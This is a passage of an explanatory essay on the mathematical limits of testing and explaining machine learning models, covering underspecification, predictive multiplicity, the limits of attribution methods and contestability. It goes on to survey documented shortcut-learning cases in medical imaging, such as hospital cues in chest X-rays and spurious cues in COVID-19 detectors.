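One assumption is that tests reveal false cues. London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma all rely on this being true of the tests that institutions actually carry out, as does Kroll, who puts validation ahead of explanation. A held-out test that shares the false cue clearly won't reveal it. Tests at other sites may, but this depends on how often the same cue turns up in several places and on whether developers look for it.

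Another claim is that explanations reveal what tests miss. Vredenburgh believes that existing methods can provide useful high-level accounts of complex models at low cost. Rudin thinks such accounts are untrustworthy. If she is right, the duty Grant and colleagues describe would usually rule out black boxes, whereas a reliable method of explanation would make many of them acceptable. Karlan and Kugelberg's case would weaken if a large share of bad decisions could have been caught only with an explanation.

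Someone also has to notice the fault once it is visible. Rudin's three rules protect defendants only if judges and lawyers read them critically, and a radiologist who sees a highlighted corner of an X-ray must recognise it as a warning sign. Kroll fears that readers may instead trust a model more because it came with an explanation.

A person who finds an error must be able to get the decision reversed. Vredenburgh says that an explanation of why someone lost her benefits won't help her overturn the decision if she has no way to appeal. She adds that an appeals process does little for people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

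## Mathematical limits on what tests and explanations reveal

People who would rely on tests or explanations to check an AI make claims about what those checks can reveal. Some of these claims can be proved or disproved mathematically. A proof can show that a test or an explanation cannot answer a particular question, no matter how carefully someone uses it.

### Two models with the same loss

Training software looks for a model f that makes the average loss over the n training records small:

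L(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

This formula depends only on the labels and the model's scores, not on how f computes the scores. Two models that give the same scores on these n records therefore have the same loss, however they score other records.

In a hypothetical version of the X-ray hospital, the scanner mark appears on exactly those images where the lungs look diseased, and the lungs' appearance matches the true diagnosis nine times in ten. Model A gives a score of 0.9 when the lungs look diseased and 0.1 when they don't. Model B ignores the lungs and gives 0.9 when it finds the mark and 0.1 when it doesn't. With the squared loss ℓ = (y − f(x))², each model has a loss of 0.01 on nine images in ten and 0.81 on the tenth, so both average 0.09. They also tie on held-out images from the same hospital. At a second hospital, where the mark falls at random on half the images,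 A still averages 0.09, but B is right only half the time and averages (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41.

A bigger test at the first hospital helps only if it includes images on which A and B differ. If they differ on one image in 1,000, a held-out set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such images. If it contains one or two, the models' accuracy differs by at most 0.2 percentage points, which a developer would attribute to chance.

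### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. They distinguish this from cases where a model that relies on a shortcut scores better than a sound one. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgment, which may have been based on information missing from the photographs, so the most accurate model for those photographs had to use it. Retraining such a network would produce the same defect every time. When a procedure is underspecified, however, a sound model scores about as well as the others, and arbitrary details of training determine whether the developers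 get it.

An epidemic gives the simplest example. The standard model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. Infections grow at 0.2 a day both when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20. But if the model is run past this early stage, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. Software that fits the model to early counts will return one pair of values or another depending on its starting guess.

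D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in large networks by training copies that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Fifty copies of a common image classifier all got about 75.9% of ordinary test pictures right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The researchers also trained copies of a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The copies were about equally good at the task, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

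D'Amour and colleagues' medical results are less dramatic. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Ten copies of a skin-condition model varied in accuracy within some skin types, but the variation looked like more than sampling noise for only one type, and they call that analysis exploratory. Ten copies can't represent every model a training procedure might return, so agreement among them would not have proved that the procedure was well specified.

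These findings support Kroll's demand for validation, but approving a training procedure once isn't enough, because the models it produces may behave differently. Developers have to test the particular model they intend to use, on cases where the cues they care about would lead to different decisions.

### Predictive multiplicity

When models perform almost equally well but give the same person different decisions, the choice of model can settle that person's outcome. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) call this problem *predictive multiplicity* in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. In a lending version of their small example, a bank has records of 100 past borrowers with two yes/no features. Borrowers with exactly one of the features repaid, and the rest defaulted. The bank adds up points for each feature and approves anyone whose total is above a cutoff.

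| 25 borrowers with | What happened | Model a | Model b | Model c | Model d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Defaulted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Only the second | Repaid | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Only the first | Repaid | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Both | Defaulted | Approve | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model is correct for 75 borrowers, and no points score can be correct for more. Any two of the models differ on 50 borrowers, and no borrower gets the same decision from all four.

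Marx and colleagues measure this in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose decision would change under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose decisions would change if the institution switched to a single competitor. In the example these are 100% and 50%. Two models can give a person different yes/no decisions only if one of them is wrong about that person, which limits the discrepancy to

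2 × (error rate of the best model) + (extra error allowed in a competitor).

If the best model is wrong 2% of the time and a competing model is wrong at most 3% of the time, the two can disagree on no more than 5% of cases. Models that predict reoffending are wrong around a third of the time, so the limit on their disagreement is too high to rule out much.

They then calculated both measures exactly for eight sets of American criminal justice records. In one set, drawn from the Florida records behind the best-known criticism of COMPAS, a model within one percentage point of the best would change 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one such model. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight sets. In the data on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*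 (2022) extends both measures to risk scores by counting people whose estimated risk changes by more than a chosen amount.

All the competing models in the 2019 study are points-based scores that a lawyer could read in full. Marx and colleagues print two of them, which both err on 33.4% of test cases but make opposite predictions about the same person. This qualifies the previous section's case for readable models, because a defendant who can read the rule may find that it uses only sensible evidence, even though an equally sensible and accurate rule would have cleared him.

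### How three kinds of explanation work

When nobody can read the model itself, institutions turn to post hoc explanations. An *attribution* gives each feature a number for its share in the output. One way to calculate such numbers is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It approximates the model near a single case with a much simpler formula:

1. Divide the case into pieces that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
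2. Make many variants of the case by removing pieces at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its scores.
4. Give more weight to variants that closely resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores, using only a few pieces. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. The explanation for one message put weight on the word "Posting", from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. The explanation exposed a spurious cue that had helped the classifier score well on the held-out test.

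They also describe cases where LIME must fail. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches can explain why. If the model's scores are strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear formula will fit them. Because LIME uses random variants, two runs on the same case can also give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

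*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to features under the name SHAP. Let F be the set of all M features, and let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in a set S are known. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

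where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the jump in the score when feature i appears after those in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features came before it. The Shapley value is therefore the average jump.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this formula has all three of these properties: the shares account for the whole output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Someone must also decide how to handle an "unknown" feature, because most models need a value for every feature. SHAP fills in values from other people and averages the resulting scores. To save time, the software often assumes that features vary independently, so it may run the model on a 19-year-old with 30 years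 of employment.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for an input x′ that gets a different decision and is as close as possible to the original input x. The result depends on how the designers measure closeness, such as whether they count $1,000 of income as a bigger change than one missed payment. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that most methods find a close alternative but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

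### One attribution, two rules

Suppose a loan file can contain two adverse entries, x₁ for a missed payment and x₂ for having no steady job, each recorded as 1 if present and 0 if not. One bank refuses applicants who have both entries (x₁ AND x₂), and another refuses those who have at least one (x₁ OR x₂). A score of 1 means refusal. An applicant with both entries has the input (1,1), so both banks refuse her. The Shapley calculation uses a clean file, (0,0), as the baseline, so an unknown entry counts as 0.

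| Entries known | x₁ AND x₂ | x₁ OR x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 1 |
| No steady job only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two possible orders, each with probability one half. The share of the missed payment is

- under AND: ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = ½
- under OR: ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = ½

The rules treat both entries alike, so the lack of a steady job also gets one half. Both banks would truthfully tell her that each entry accounted for half of the refusal.

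Suppose the missed payment is a clerk's mistake. Removing it would change her input to (0,1), so the AND bank would approve the loan but the OR bank would still refuse it. She can't learn from the attribution whether the entry is worth disputing, even though the calculation is exact and both rules are very simple.

Other explanations can distinguish the AND rule from the OR rule in this case. If LIME gives all four variants equal weight, it also produces one half for each entry under both rules. But the more weight it gives to files that differ from hers in only one entry, the closer the coefficients get to 1 under AND and 0 under OR. A counterfactual explanation would change one entry at the AND bank and both at the OR bank. At the AND bank, however, it might name the job instead of the false entry, which is the weakness Huang and Grote point out.

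A single number for each feature can't express how features combine. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves the related result that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed where these fail.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem extends far beyond AND and OR. They consider every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is *linear* if each feature's share depends only on that feature's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP has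 both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from the baseline to the case.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives an approval probability of 0.6 at $50,000 and 0.4 at the baseline of $20,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. The probability might still be rising at $50,000, or it might have peaked at $40,000 and be falling. The attribution is +0.2 either way, so an applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help her.

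The theorem concerns anyone who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously over that range and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline puts some weight beyond the range.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple bent-line shapes outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

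Bilodeau and colleagues first show that, for any behaviour inside the range and any number φ, the family contains a model with that behaviour and an attribution of φ. It follows that two models can behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still have the same attribution. Suppose someone uses the attribution to test whether a model responds to a scanner mark. Let *sensitivity* be the probability that the test detects a response when there is one, and *specificity* the probability that it finds none when there is none, each measured for the least favourable model in the family. Then

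specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. The same limit applies to someone asking whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result.

People still make the inferences that this rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival comparison because their Shapley values were near zero. But a feature can also have a Shapley value of zero when the model responds strongly to it near the case being explained and its effects elsewhere cancel out.

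Several things escape the theorem. If a model is known to be linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient, which measures the model's response to an infinitesimal change, is reliable for small enough changes because it ignores the distant baseline. And anyone who can run the model as often as they like can change the feature and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that n random changes will reveal a response of size ε with probability at least

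1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm, where L limits how fast the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 queries give a 90% chance of detection. Costs rise steeply when several features may act together. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, the guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries.

An auditor who suspected the scanner mark could therefore get an answer without an attribution method. If the auditor didn't suspect it, an attribution over the whole image might suggest where to look, as LIME did with "Posting", but someone would then have to check the suggestion by experiment.

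Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for explanations that such experiments could refute. They imagine a translation network trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find an internal unit that is active whenever the network chooses the masculine form. The unit may respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the stated gender, which would be correct. The training text fits both readings, just as the images at the first hospital fit both models, so the researchers need to test the unit on sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not.

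### What would show that a decision was wrong

A person who wants a decision reversed has a narrower question than someone studying the whole model. Freiesleben and colleagues define precisely what she would have to establish. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay, and suppose the bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ of 0.8. There are three decisions to compare:

- d*, the decision the bank would make if it knew Y;
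- d(x), the decision based on p(x), the true probability of repayment among people with her true features x;
- d̂(x̃), the decision the bank actually makes, using its model's estimate p̂ and the features x̃ in its file.

The actual decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from d*, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from d(x). Suppose the bank refuses 100 people whose true chance of repaying is 0.7. Seventy of them would have repaid, so their refusals are normatively contestable. None of the 100 refusals is epistemically contestable, because the bank accepted mistakes of this kind when it set the threshold.

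Explanations are usually thought to help people contest decisions by revealing something that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such conflicts and show that, even if common sense is right, each proves only that the model makes an error on some input close to the person's.

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and, according to a counterfactual explanation, would have approved her if her income had been $100 higher. She reasonably objects that such similar people should get the same decision. If so, one of the two decisions is a mistake, but it may be the approval at the higher income rather than her rejection.

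With LIME, the conflict might be a negative coefficient for income. If more income can only improve the true chance of repayment, and the linear formula fits closely enough, the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere nearby, but perhaps not by enough to change a decision. The model may put her chance at 0.72 and a slightly richer person's at 0.70, when the true figures are 0.70 and 0.72. All four numbers are below 0.8, so refusing her is correct. A negative coefficient is weaker evidence than the counterfactual, because it doesn't show that the bank would decide anyone's application wrongly.

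Anchors, developed by the researchers who made LIME, looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the same decision in nearby cases. It might report that applicants with short job histories are nearly always refused. An applicant may believe that her high salary justifies approval regardless of her job history. If she is right, and enough nearby applicants have both a short job history and a high salary, the bank decides some of their cases wrongly, though perhaps not hers.

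A bank could concede all three points and keep its decision, since most models make errors somewhere. The errors are still a reason to look more closely. Freiesleben and colleagues expect other kinds of explanation to have the same limit, but have proved it only for these three.

### Three kinds of evidence for reversal

They argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify, by the decision maker's own standards, reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank retrains its model 100 times, varying only choices it has no reason to prefer, and 60 versions refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Whichever decision the true probability supports, at least 40 versions are wrong about her. In general, the chance that a randomly chosen version is wrong is at least the smaller of the two shares.

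That smaller share can never exceed one half, so multiplicity can show at most that a refusal was close to arbitrary, not that it was probably wrong. Whether she should then get the loan depends on who deserves the benefit of the doubt, which the theorem doesn't settle. Agreement among the versions is also poor evidence that the decision was right. If all 100 rely on the same spurious cue, like the ink on the skin photographs, they may all refuse her, which would make the lower limit zero.

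An *incorrect feature value* gives her a more direct case. If she can prove that the missed payment never happened, and the model approves her once the entry is removed, the decision is epistemically contestable. The proof assumes that the model is otherwise correct, which a bank could deny only by admitting doubts about the model it uses on everyone. She needs to see her file and run the model on the corrected version, which would also show whether the bank is an AND bank or an OR bank.

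The remaining kind is *neglected overruling evidence*, which is true information that the model did not use and that would change the decision if it did. For example, a student may have dated drafts of an essay that software flagged as cheating. The neurologist's testimony about the removed tumour, from the previous section, is another example. Freiesleben and colleagues support using such evidence with a theorem that decisions based on more features contain, on average, no more errors than decisions based on fewer, provided the probabilities are exactly right.

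They state this for the number of wrong decisions, but that version is guaranteed to hold only when the threshold is one half. Suppose the bank's threshold is a 0.8 chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each have a chance of 0.81. The bank approves them all, and 38 default. New evidence then splits them into 100 people with a chance of 0.79 and 100 with a chance of 0.83. The bank now refuses the first group, of whom 79 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 17 default, so its errors rise from 38 to 96. The theorem holds again if the errors are weighted as the threshold implies. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a default costs four times as much as a wrongly refused loan, and when each default counts as four errors, the total falls from 152 to 147. More evidence therefore improves decisions by the bank's own standard, but the bank may wrongly refuse more applicants as a result.

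This follows from taking the decision maker's standards as given. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes never reach a court and an institution is more likely to yield to an argument from its own principles. They leave aside whether the threshold is too harsh, whether the aim is unjust, and whether the model uses evidence that discriminates. If a welfare office has decided to penalise every inaccurate claim, a claimant who made an honest mistake has no grounds for complaint on this account. If the office wants to punish only fraud, its decision against her is wrong by its own standard. Retraining the model won't reveal the fault, because every version learns from the same bad label. Checking her file may not reveal it either, because the file may contain no false entry. She would need overruling evidence of her honesty and an official willing to consider it.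 Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that European data protection law already entitles people to much of this evidence.

### How often the failures happen

The proofs do not show how often these failures occur in systems in use. The theorem on attributions concerns the worst-case model in a very large family, and ordinary training may seldom produce anything like it. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They calculate that the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time for one family of simple curves with a random coefficient, but banks do not draw their models from that family. They also tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on ordinary networks using eight public datasets, and both methods did little better than guessing in almost every experiment.

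Even a single kind of failure varies widely in frequency. Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 4% in one set of criminal justice records and 53% in another, with the same kind of model and the same definition. To learn how often an attribution misleads a bank's applicants, someone would have to change the entries in real files, run them through the bank's model and count the decisions that differ from what the attribution suggested.

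## Misguided evidence found inside trained models

Researchers have been finding trained models that rely on bad evidence since the 1990s. They take a finished model, usually one with good test results, and work out which cues it uses. Most of the famous cases involve medical images and models that are now several years old. These cases still matter because they show that ordinary training produces the failures that the proofs allow, and because each discovery depended on somebody having a reason to look.

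### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features. *AUC* is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers nevertheless rejected the networks as too risky for real patients.

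*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced readable rules, one of which said that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

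The records were accurate, but as in the child welfare example from the first section, the label reflected what happened after somebody had intervened. A held-out test could not have revealed this problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care.

The team knew several ways to repair the networks, such as removing asthma from the records and retraining. But they worried because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The team never looked inside the networks for the asthma pattern, but assumed it was there because the simpler method had found it. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them correct it by changing one number.

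Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the project's patients, 1,542 of whom had died, with a newer kind of readable model. It computes a risk score

s = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A patient with a score of −2.2 has a 10% chance of dying. If asthma contributed −0.5 (an invented figure), that chance would fall to about 6%, and anyone who looked at the graph for asthma would see that it lowers the risk.

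The readable model had an AUC of 0.858 on 4,352 held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model performed nearly as well as they did. This fits Rudin's claim about tables with meaningful columns. The model again learned that asthma lowers the risk. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower it, two patterns the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they left this for further investigation.

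Whether the asthma curve is a mistake depends on the decision the model is used for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare under the care they usually get. He says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

### A tag in the corner of a photograph

People found the asthma rule because they could read it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) inspects models that nobody can read. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through a model to divide the model's score among the pixels of the image. Plotting each pixel's share over the image produces a heatmap.

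Researchers compared a deep neural network with an older type of classifier, both trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the usual test. For a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap covered the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's was concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner naming the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The tags had long gone unnoticed, as people rarely look through a collection of that size picture by picture.

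Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures, because a heatmap alone would have been weak evidence given the limits on attributions described in the previous section. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs sharply weakened the older classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

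The tag cannot explain all of the classifier's correct answers, since most horse photographs had no tag. For other pictures it relied on the horse and rider, or on wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding. Some of its answers were therefore based on sound evidence and others on a false cue, and its overall accuracy did not show which were which.

The deep network also used misguided evidence to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of the others. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to identify them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye without noticing this, and found it only when software sorted the heatmaps into groups.

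Researchers often call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

### Which hospital took the X-ray

By 2018 developers had reported promising results for X-ray models, but no one had checked whether they worked at hospitals that had not supplied training images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this in the source of the scanner-mark example, a study with the preprint title *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. Their chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia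 for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. On the Mount Sinai images alone its AUC was 0.805, and on the NIH images alone 0.733. A model can normally do better on a mixture than on each of its parts only if it gains something from knowing which part an image belongs to. That knowledge helped here because 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays at all, gave an AUC of 0.861. On images from Indiana, where this difference could not help, the network's AUC was 0.815.

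Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to identify the institution each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. One clue was the technicians' metal token. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough alone to identify its source.

The lower score at Indiana could have had other causes, since the institutions treated different patients and labelled their images differently. To isolate the effect of the hospital cue, Zech and colleagues drew five samples that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between them. Each sample had 10,000 patients from each institution, and 5% of those 20,000 had pneumonia.

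| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two institutions | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When a patient's institution was unrelated to whether they had the disease, the model scored about the same everywhere. The stronger the relationship, the higher the model scored at the hospitals it was trained on and, generally, the lower it scored elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the model was using the institution as evidence.

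The danger remains when a model is trained and used at a single hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency department images from ward images every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues learned this only by going through the images by hand.

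### COVID-19 models that worked elsewhere for the wrong reason

Two years later many teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, grew suspicious because those teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the disease perfectly.

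They rebuilt such a model from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from Spain. A second model, trained on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, also did much worse on outside data. Using simpler models or stricter labels did not help.

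To see what the models used, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps and trained software to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. The software clouded the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also altered the images' borders and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, few had as large an effect when swapped.

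Half the model's performance survived in Spain, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that much of that half was not genuine. In both datasets, patients' positions differed in a similar way between positive and negative images. Networks could also tell a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, about as well on outside images as on images from the training source. If either is related to COVID-19 at both places, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. This is the situation imagined earlier, in which a second hospital also sends its sickest patients to the scanner that prints the mark.

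Zech and colleagues mention a similar problem with chest drains. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then pass tests at any hospital that uses drains, but could miss untreated patients.

### Race in X-rays, with no known cue

In all these cases the researchers could name at least some of the cues, but in *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) could not. They started from evidence that medical imaging models perform differently for different racial groups, which was puzzling because radiologists can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. For Black patients the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when they tested each network on the other two collections.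 Networks could also predict race, somewhat less well, from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck and hand.

Banerjee and colleagues then tried to find the cue by testing one explanation after another.

- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' recorded diseases with at most 0.61.
- Hiding the brightest parts of the image, where dense bone shows, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or above.
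- When they cut the image into nine squares and deleted any one of them, performance hardly changed. A single square from the top row was nearly enough.
- Some networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team weren't sure they were X-rays.

The researchers concluded that the information is spread throughout the image and they could not isolate it. A local scanner setting is an unlikely explanation because results were also good at other hospitals, but a combination of many small differences remains possible.

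The next step in their argument is less secure. They took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the network's internal numbers contain information about race, but this does not establish that the network uses that information to diagnose disease. Race is so easy to recover from these images that almost any detailed summary of an image would probably contain it. A direct test would be to change the cue that reveals race and see whether the diagnosis changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, but nobody has yet identified that cue.

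For the same reason, nobody can judge whether the cue should count. A source tag is clearly no evidence of a horse, and doctors can argue about whether asthma should count because they know why the pattern exists. If a diagnostic network relied on whatever distinguishes Black patients' X-rays, it might be using a difference in tissue that matters for the disease, or a difference in how technicians had treated the patients. A hospital would have good reason to accept the first and reject the second. The hospital can still compare the network's error rates for Black and white patients, and Banerjee and colleagues recommend looking for racial bias this way instead of trying to delete race from the images.

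### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose a target that knee X-rays could not plausibly reveal. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* describes how they trained models on more than 25,000 X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. ZME Science gives scores of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. These are modest, but the researchers say they are better than chance. They also say that knees contain no hidden information about diet.

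The likely cues were ordinary facts about the patients and the clinics. A related paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), reports that the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken could be identified from the image with over 95% accuracy. People in different places eat differently, so knowing the centre helps to predict diet. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the software could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Some of the cues were known but still hard to remove. ZME Science reports that the models still found such patterns after the images had been extensively processed to make them more alike.

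The study is mainly a warning to scientists. If a network had predicted heart disease equally well from the same knee images, a journal might have published the result as a discovery.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work continues to find shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered up different parts of medical images and measured how well neural networks still performed. It found strong evidence that networks reading chest X-rays relied on irrelevant regions, but no such sign in networks detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye. The paper warns against taking reassurance from the glaucoma result, because a model can use the right region of an image and still pick the wrong feature within it. The networks were of the same general type as those of Zech and colleagues, so the findings may not carry over to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about an image.

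Developers of medical AI increasingly start from a *foundation model*, a large network that someone else has trained on a broad collection of data, and adapt it to their own task. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) notes that a shortcut in the original network can spread to every tool built on it. This is a reason to expect the problem, but not evidence of how often it occurs.

*RoentMod* (2026), which introduces software for editing chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, lists their familiar causes: differences between hospitals and wards; patients' age, sex and size; and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Yet Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that developers still often use test sets containing the same false cues as the training data.

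### What a search can miss

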